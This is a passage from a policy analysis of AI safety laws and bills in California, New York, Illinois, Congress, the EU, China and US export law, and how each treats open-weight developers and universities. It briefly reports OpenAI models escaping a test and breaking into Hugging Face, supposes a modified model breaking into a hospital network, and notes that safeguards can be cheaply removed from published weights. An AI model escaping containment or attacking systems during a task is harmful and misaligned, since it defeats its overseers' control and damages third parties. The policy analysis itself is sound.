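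Governor Newsom also asked experts to propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047, would lead them. In the group's final report, Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill but recommended public information about safety practices, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting incidents. Licensing was not among their main principles.

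### California, New York and Illinois

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the law requires large companies to publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and to report critical incidents. It protects whistleblowers and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Like SB 1047, it provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

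New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed later in 2025. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The table draws mainly on a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

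| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million after the first | $3 million after the first |
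| Permission needed before release | No | No | No |

All three laws are disclosure rules, though Illinois also requires independent audits. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must report serious incidents and publish a report when releasing the model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Only developers with high revenue, which California sets at more than $500 million a year, must also publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks and, in Illinois, undergo the audits.

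The duties in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison apply whether or not a model's weights are open. California's law treats a model as deployed when its developer lets others use, modify or copy it, so publishing weights counts. An open developer can comply by publishing the required documents with the weights, much as OpenAI published a model card for gpt-oss. The developer's framework must cover the security of model weights, but it can describe how the developer protects them before release. The comparison lists no duty to shut down copies held by others or to guarantee the safety of derivatives.

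That removes the objection about control, and the thresholds remove most of the objection about cost. A non-profit that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to write a report and watch for incidents, but its low revenue would exempt it from the framework and the audit. The revenue threshold exempts universities less reliably. Stanford takes in far more than $500 million a year, so it would probably count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model.

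The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. A university's commercial spin-off therefore could not have relied on it. The exclusion made little practical difference, since academics do not train models large enough for the act to cover, but it would matter more to a future university consortium with enough public money to train a frontier model.

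Nobody appears to have measured how these laws have affected open releases. American companies, including Reflection AI and Amazon, have kept publishing weights since California's law took effect in January 2026. This is weak evidence that the laws are harmless, because at least one of these models, Reflection's Beam, was probably trained with well under 10^26 FLOP and so fell outside their main provisions. If a company withholds a large model, it will be hard to tell whether the reason was a reporting duty or commercial strategy. Congress may also override the state laws before their effects become clear.

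### Knowledge and control

The changes to SB 1047 suggest a more general drafting rule, which Derek Slater has since proposed for technology laws in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026). He argues that legislators too often assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and governs what happens afterwards. He would still regulate open developers, but he wants each person's or company's duties to match what they know and control, without a broad obligation to monitor everyone who later uses their work.

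His main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to collect users' ages when they set up an account and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux may have no user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators limited it to complete consumer products and exempted those who distribute software under terms that let others copy, change and share it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

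Slater concludes from this that open developers need people with technical and legal expertise to take part while legislators are still writing a bill. SB 1047 supports him, since the limit on the shutdown duty and the fine-tuning threshold both came from such discussions. But a small laboratory that can't afford to follow every amendment in every state, as a company like Meta can, may learn about a badly worded definition only after it has become law.

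Slater's principle clearly rules out a duty to shut down or monitor copies of an AI model on other people's computers. It is less helpful in deciding whether a developer should publish a dangerous model. Before release, the developer has complete control of the weights and knows that others can cheaply remove the safeguards. A supporter of SB 1047 could therefore accept the principle and still hold the developer responsible for the decision to publish.

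The age law was also easier to fix because, after exempting Linux distributors, legislators could still require Apple and Microsoft to check the ages of most users. If they exempted the publisher of a dangerous model, the closest substitute would be to regulate the companies that host it, but those rules would not cover anyone running the model on private hardware.

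## Federal proposals to approve or block models

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules than any state has passed. Some proposals would require developers to get approval before releasing a powerful model, and others would let officials block a release. None of them was law in early December 2026. Their effect on open-weight developers and universities often depends on how a bill defines "developer" and "release", not on any rule written for either group.

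### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page licensing framework in September 2023. Four months earlier, at the hearing where Altman recommended licensing, Hawley had warned that industries usually capture their regulators. The framework nevertheless proposed an independent body to license both advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have had to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The framework had no provisions on open weights or universities. Many open models have since overtaken GPT-4, so a licence requirement fixed at that level would now cover models behind the frontier.

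The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a full licensing bill in 2024. It sorted AI systems into tiers by risk, required permits for the riskier ones, and included a fast-track form for plainly harmless tools. The form could spare a university group a long application for a weather model, but it would help much less with an open general-purpose model, because the developer can rarely show that such a model lacks a dangerous ability. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a LessWrong post, wanted "a strong stand against dangerous open-weight models", so the draft evidently disappointed some supporters of strict control.

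In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office. Its definition of "deploy" included any release of a covered model outside the developer's custody, so publishing weights would have counted. Its definition of a developer was more troubling for academics because it included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. A doctoral student who spent an afternoon adapting a large open model would have become a covered developer. California's legislators had avoided this result four months earlier by setting a $10 million spending minimum for fine-tuning.

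The AI Frontiers commentary cites congressional proposals under which only low-risk frontier models could have been licensed for open release. Under such a rule, a model above the threshold could still be considered safe to publish openly, but a model that qualified for a more limited licence could be refused open release.

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have barred developers from deploying an advanced model, including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme. Violations would have cost $1 million a day. Officials could also have demanded a model's weights, which could alarm a company that keeps its weights private but would matter little to a developer about to publish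 them. How close the bill came to licensing depends on whether officials could have treated a bad test result as a failure to comply.

### The bills of 2026

The current round of federal proposals began in June 2026 with a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have required frontier developers to make disclosures and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), overridden state AI laws for three years. IAPP's *A view from DC* also mentions provisions that open developers and academics might have welcomed, including general support for AI research and several cybersecurity studies focused on open-source models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed,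 but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, the day before Nvidia and others published their letter on open weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, explains that the new bill dropped the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill therefore lost the draft's support for research but kept its duties on developers. The post calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached", because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model.

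In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). An open-weight developer could meet a duty to contain a model during testing, but not a duty that continued after release. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence, rather than licensing it, and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

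Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would assess each company periodically and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to ask a judge to stop the release, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026).

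This arrangement is fairly protective of open developers, since they may release a model unless the government persuades a court to block it. Safety advocates objected for the same reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft does not fit well with the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to eliminate open competitors, although a bill that is lenient toward open developers can also be lenient toward Anthropic.

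*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under discussion by early December: the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December; a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before a release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Trahan is still discussing it with Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

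The SAFE draft has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, and its terms may change. When the sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The table compares the proposals. "None" means that the text has no provision on the point, while "unconfirmed" means that it may have one.

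| Proposal | Who is covered | Before release | Open weights | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | Licence | None | None |
| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Developers of systems in the riskier tiers | Permit, with a fast-track form for harmless tools | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
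| Romney bill, 2024 | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a covered model | Federal safety review | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Unconfirmed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers of advanced models | Compliance with a federal evaluation programme | Open release needs compliance too | Unconfirmed |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers | Disclosure | Cybersecurity studies | General research support |
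| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 FLOP | Published report, no approval | Publishing weights counts as deployment; no exemption | None |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Frontier laboratories | Periodic outside evaluation; a court can block | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation; government can block | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
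| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Developers of advanced models | Outside evaluation and approval | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Government testing and standards; government can block | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

MONITOR's treatment of open weights matters most because it is the only one of the three current bills that requires permission. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising the Trump administration's existing approach. The administration had disclaimed such an approach in a 2 June executive order, which stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress argues that this and later steps amount to de facto licensing.

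The administration's later framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns. If MONITOR excluded open models, as the voluntary scheme of August did, it would license only closed ones, the opposite of what critics of licensing predict. If it covered every advanced model, it would be the first of the current bills to fit the critics' description.

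### The definitions in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is detailed enough to show how it would affect open developers. The bill covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

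| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

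A developer must meet both conditions to move up a tier. This rule suits universities better than the revenue threshold in California's law. Stanford easily takes in $50 million, but it would also have to spend $1 billion on AI in three years to count as large. A start-up with rich investors but few customers would also stay in the bottom tier.

The bottom tier has no financial minimum, so a non-profit or a university consortium that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish reports, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Representative Scott Franklin said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill focused only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, but this is true only of the heavier duties.

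The Commerce Department could raise the compute and cost thresholds but not lower them. An open developer that starts training a model below the thresholds can therefore be sure that officials will not designate it later, whereas the European Commission can designate such models. The law also could not cover cheaper models with dangerous abilities unless Congress amended it.

Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the bill defines the term as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Releasing the weights of a model previously available only through a hosted service can also count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. A developer that hosted a model first and released its weights later would probably file twice. The extra burden is modest, and the second report would have to include any assessment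 of what changes once people can alter the model.

Other wording reduces the burden on open developers. Large developers must protect "nonpublic" weights from theft, so the duty ends when they publish the weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company could let academics test the weights before release without first publishing a report.

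One clause of the bill requires large developers to register, not to obtain a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file and a fee paid to the Commerce Department. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no authority to reject it because of what a model can do. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for a missing safety report.

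Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the definition could cause difficulty because it includes unauthorised modification of the weights and "loss of control" of the model. If an open model's terms of use prohibited removing its safeguards, every altered version that the developer learned about might be a reportable incident. This could create a perverse incentive to permit all modifications. Publishing weights might also count as a loss of control unless the department's rules specified otherwise.

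It is also unclear whether the definition of a frontier developer covers people who fine-tune someone else's model. A fine-tuned copy of a 10^26 FLOP model seems to remain a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. Whoever fine-tuned it might then have to publish a report and watch for incidents, like the doctoral student under Romney's bill. The definition more naturally covers only developers that used that much computing themselves, since it refers to an entity that trained the model "using" it. Adding a sentence that excludes computing somebody else paid for would remove the ambiguity.

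Like SB 1047, the bill would not let a developer excuse dangerous instructions because another frontier model already provides them. But verifiers would also consider benefits, which many safety standards do not. They would judge whether a very large developer had reduced its models' risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them, so Nvidia could argue that an open release would help defenders or researchers.

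### One open release under three bills

Suppose a fictional American company, Alder, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to publish the weights in March. Computing for the run would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. Over three years, Alder has earned $60 million and spent $400 million on AI. Assume that each bill's threshold covers the model and that the bill's duties are already in force.

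Under the July version of FRONTIER, Alder would be in the bottom tier. It would publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and any risk assessments made under its own safety framework, though it would not need to have a framework. Nobody outside the company would have to test the model, and Alder could publish the report at the same time as the weights.

If Nvidia released the same model, it would presumably count as a very large developer and need a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess Nvidia's safety practices at least every six months but would not have to approve each release, and the model itself would not need a license.

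MONITOR also relies on independent organisations for testing, but Alder would have to wait for approval after the tests. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require it (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The important details for Alder would be who pays for the tests and whether the testers try to remove the model's safeguards, as someone who downloaded the weights could.

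SAFE would involve the government earliest. Its evaluators would work inside Alder and test the model both before the company's staff could put it to use and before release. That would give an open developer time to fix problems while it still controlled every copy. Placing evaluators inside a consortium of 20 universities would be harder than placing them inside one company with one office.

Under MONITOR, the regulator could block a model by withholding approval. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and a model that failed the federal standards could not be released. SAFE is therefore close to pre-approval in practice, though Hashim and colleagues call only MONITOR "licensing".

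FRONTIER would leave the decision with Alder unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. Such an order requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk, so the disaster itself need not be impending. A Secretary could argue that publishing dangerous weights would create the risk at once, even if nobody used them for months. The order may apply to "particular means or channels of access", so the Secretary could let Alder sell a hosted service but forbid it to publish the weights.

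A first order would last up to 45 days and require only a preliminary determination. Alder could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but until the Secretary issued a final order, Alder could challenge the first one in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new one. The two orders could therefore delay Alder by 135 days before any renewal. By Raschka's measure, the best open model trails closed ones by less time than that, so Alder's model could lose most of its commercial value even if the Secretary eventually relented.

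The Secretary can stop an open release only by acting before it happens, but Alder does not have to tell anyone about a release until the day of publication. Under the bill, the government would learn about the largest companies' models in advance through their verifiers and regular risk reports, but it might not learn about an equally capable model from a small open developer. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to file their reports 30 days before publishing weights. Alder would have to wait a month but still would not need permission to publish.

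What happens when the regulator does nothing may matter as much as its formal powers. In that case, Alder publishes on schedule under FRONTIER but has to wait under MONITOR unless the law sets a deadline. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the work that the July bill would give a new office, from licensing verifiers to reviewing every incident report, and doubts that the office would have the capacity. An overworked office that also had to approve models would delay all developers, and open developers are the least able to withstand delays. Automatically approving applications after, say, 60 days would prevent long delays, but a model that nobody can withdraw might then be published only because the office had a backlog.

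Suppose Alder publishes its model's weights in March, and in May researchers show that a cheaply altered copy can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. None of the three bills can make the weights secret again.

FRONTIER has the broadest written scope. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order covers every model made by modifying Alder's weights. It also covers models developed after the order that rely substantially on Alder's outputs, weights or internal representations. But an order binds only Alder, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. Alder would have to take down its download page and hosted service, and a cloud company that hosted the model under a contract with Alder would probably have to stop too. The order would not bind a stranger who downloaded the file in March and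 runs it independently.

The Secretary would have direct authority over that stranger only if the stranger counted as a frontier developer. The broad reading of the fine-tuning clause would therefore give the government more power over dangerous derivatives, but it would also impose reporting duties on academics who make harmless ones. Congress would do better to create a separate power over people who host or make dangerous copies, so that the department would not have to treat every student who fine-tunes a model as a frontier developer. Even then, the power could only reduce the number of copies in use. People who break an emergency order face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, but attackers abroad have little reason to fear these penalties.

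MONITOR's regulator could hold back Alder's next model, but revoking approval for the first one would have no effect on existing copies. SAFE's emergency power to halt models has the same limit. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a modified copy of Alder's model broke into a hospital's network while doing a routine task for its owner, the hospital might sue Alder, the person who modified the model, or both. A law that held Alder responsible for every copy could deter open release even after the government had approved the model. A cut-off for substantial changes by others, like the one in SB 1047, would limit Alder's liability.

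SAFE could also affect Alder before its next release. The bill would let CAISI, the federal testing body, hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A limit on growth can restrict a company that is catching up more than it restricts the leader. If Alder went from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year while the leader went from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27, Alder's compute would have grown tenfold and the leader's would only have doubled, but Alder would still be using a tenth as much. CAISI could prevent this by applying the limit only near the frontier.

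Most of SAFE's measures would not begin for 18 months, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If open models kept trailing closed ones by three to seven months, people could download models as capable as today's best closed ones about a year before SAFE's testing rules took effect.

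## Existing rules in the European Union, China and US export law

While Congress debates its bills, open-weight developers already face rules elsewhere. The European Union places duties on developers who offer general-purpose AI models there, and China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. US export law came closest to licensing weights themselves, but the government abandoned that rule days before companies had to comply. None of these regimes has made open developers get permission before publishing weights, so they offer only indirect evidence about frontier licensing, by showing how open developers behave under lighter rules and how far governments have been willing to go.

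### Duties without a licence in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer may release a general-purpose model without prior approval. Releasing one triggers legal duties, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the Commission thinks the law covers, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written description. It first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research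 non-profits, and it did not think these were typical of the models the law should cover. The law therefore does not cover most university training, which uses less computing than that. It also does not cover models that can do only narrow tasks, such as forecasting the weather, however much computing went into them.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out an exemption for open-source releases of general-purpose models. The exemption no longer applies once a model counts as posing systemic risk, normally above 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

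| Duty | Closed model, below 10^25 | Open-source model, below 10^25 | Any model above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
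| Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |
| Permission before release | No | No | No |

Apertus and Olmo 3 were trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a range in which open-source developers must write a copyright policy and summarise their training data. That is little extra work for projects that already publish their data. An open developer that passes 10^25 FLOP loses the entire open-source exemption and takes on the same safety duties as OpenAI. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, but does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

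Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the most extreme of its powers. Like other blocking powers, this one is weak against weights that are already public.

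Amendments to the law in July 2026 left the open-source exemption and its limit unchanged. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they postponed duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, and extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that they gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a larger role in enforcement. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

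### Which models count as open source

Many open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption even below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A developer can't demand a separate agreement from commercial users or from companies with more than a certain number of users. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 include such a demand, which would probably disqualify the model whatever its training compute.

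A licence that bans commercial use also does not qualify for the open-source exemption. Universities often release models for non-commercial research only, sometimes because their training data came with that condition. They cannot use the exemption for these models, though a company that lets everyone use its model can. The universities may still be exempt from the law on other grounds.

The rules are more lenient toward restrictions meant for safety. A developer may verify users' identities before a download, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It may also forbid specific dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate. Open developers can still earn money by selling optional support or extra features.

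Nobel and colleagues criticise the AI Act for treating openness too simply, because it concentrates on weights and covers little else in an AI system. The exemption does require developers to publish information about a model's architecture and use, but not its training data, so the summary of training content remains compulsory. The Commission reasons that an open licence reveals little about where the data came from or whether the developer respected copyright.

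### Universities and modified models

The AI Act has three possible exemptions for academic developers. The best known, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes models made and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes product research and testing until a model reaches the market. A university can therefore train a model of any size without permission, and it has no duties under these provisions while the model stays in the laboratory.

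It is less clear whether the research exemption covers published models. A university that posts weights for anyone to use for any purpose will struggle to argue that the model exists solely for research. It could instead rely on the definition of placing a model on the market, which covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". But supply can be commercial even when it is free, and the guidelines do not say whether a university's release would count as commercial. The uncertainty matters little below 10^25 FLOP, because the remaining duties are light. It would matter much more to a university consortium that exceeded that threshold, and the European Commission would usually hold the consortium's coordinator responsible.

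Academics who adapt other people's models are much better protected. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification changes it significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly $9 million of computing at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

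If the person modifying a model can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Stanford-led group's fine-tuning run would use less than 1/300 of even this amount.

The one-third test shields students who modify models from a developer's duties, as the $10 million minimum in California's SB 1047 would have. It also has the same gap, since someone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards and posts the result takes on no provider duties. The Commission justifies the cut-off partly by saying that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's risks. This implies the developer should consider smaller ones, which include most attacks on safeguards. For models above 10^25 FLOP, some of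 the burden therefore stays with whoever published the weights.

### How open developers responded

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to those who build on the models. This avoids most of the conditions that open developers cannot meet.

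Mistral, the largest European developer of open-weight models, signed the code. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and IBM also signed, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. It can still put its models on the market, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

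The European company Mistral has kept publishing open-weight models. heise online's *Mistral 3* describes a family that includes a model with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Training it would take about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. heise online's *Mistral AI* reports that the company released another open-weight model in 2026, with 128 billion parameters. If that model uses all of them on each token, it would reach the threshold with about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than Apertus was trained on. Mistral may therefore already have published weights above the threshold, and it has at least not stayed far below it. OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights three days after the duties began.

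Some developers have withheld models from the EU. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, and its licence for Llama 4 did the same. Tencent excluded the EU from its licences for several Hunyuan models. These exclusions hurt European developers, and they happened without a licensing law.

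The AI Act was probably not Meta's main reason for excluding the EU. Meta publicly complained about uncertainty in European regulation, and its dispute with regulators at the time was over data protection law and whether it could train models on Europeans' posts. However, the Act does give developers a reason to exclude the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU and another company builds the model into a European product anyway, the other company becomes the provider and the original developer is not responsible. A small open developer abroad could therefore avoid the law by adding a sentence to its licence, and many European users would lose legal access to the model.

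It is too early to know how strictly the EU will treat open models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Developers kept releasing open models during the year when the EU's duties applied without fines, and in the few months since fines became possible. This is evidence against predictions that any serious regulation would end open development in Europe, but developers would face a different situation if they had to wait for the Commission's approval.

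### Registration in China

China's rules are closer to licensing, but they generally require approval for services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this includes any general chatbot. Although the Chinese term for this registration is closer to "filing" than "licensing", officials review the application, and the company normally can't open the service to the public until they accept it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

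The assessment mostly concerns a model's output. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should write a bank of test questions and check that the model refuses at least 95% of those it should refuse, including questions on politically forbidden subjects, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Özcan and colleagues find that the measures apply to both open and closed models. They also find that the measures focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to problems specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected abilities.

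The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and study it without registering. The measures plainly cover a public chatbot such as DeepSeek's, but it is less clear whether they cover publishing weights, because a file on a foreign website may not count as a service to the Chinese public.

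Registration still affects weights indirectly. Under the 2024 standard, companies that build services on someone else's model were supposed to choose a registered one, so an open developer that wanted Chinese customers had a reason to register too. A developer that trains a model to satisfy the censors will also usually publish the same model abroad. But once the weights are public, others can remove the government's content controls by retraining the model, as they can with other safeguards. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions it had avoided and published the new version within weeks.

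Under this system, leading Chinese open-weight developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published a series of strong models while registering their services at home. So a government can review and approve AI products before launch without destroying open development.

China's example does less to support frontier licensing. Chinese officials have been checking whether chatbots will embarrass the government, a problem a company can fix with more training and with filters on its own servers. They have not been deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish, which is the decision open developers have most reason to fear. State support also helps Chinese developers cover compliance costs that an American non-profit might not be able to afford. If Beijing adopted the export restrictions on open weights that it was reportedly considering in 2026, their effects would be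 much more relevant.

### Publication in US export law

American export controls are a true licensing system. The Export Administration Regulations require permission to send certain technology abroad or, in some cases, to share it with a foreigner inside the United States. But they generally do not apply to published technology, meaning technology the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting a file on an open website is one way to publish it, so model weights that anyone can download and share should normally fall outside the system.

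A related exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Because of it, American universities can let foreign doctoral students work on most projects without a licence for each student. An academic group that intends to publish its model can probably rely on this exclusion while the model is in development. Neither exclusion protected Anthropic from the June 2026 order, which concerned models whose weights the company had never published.

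Under the US condition about further sharing, a model may no longer count as published if its developer checks each applicant before a download and forbids them to pass the weights on. Sending the model abroad might then require a licence if the technology is on the control list. A developer that puts the same file on a public website with no checks faces less risk of this, so the condition could disadvantage the more cautious developer. The EU's guidelines handle identity checks better.

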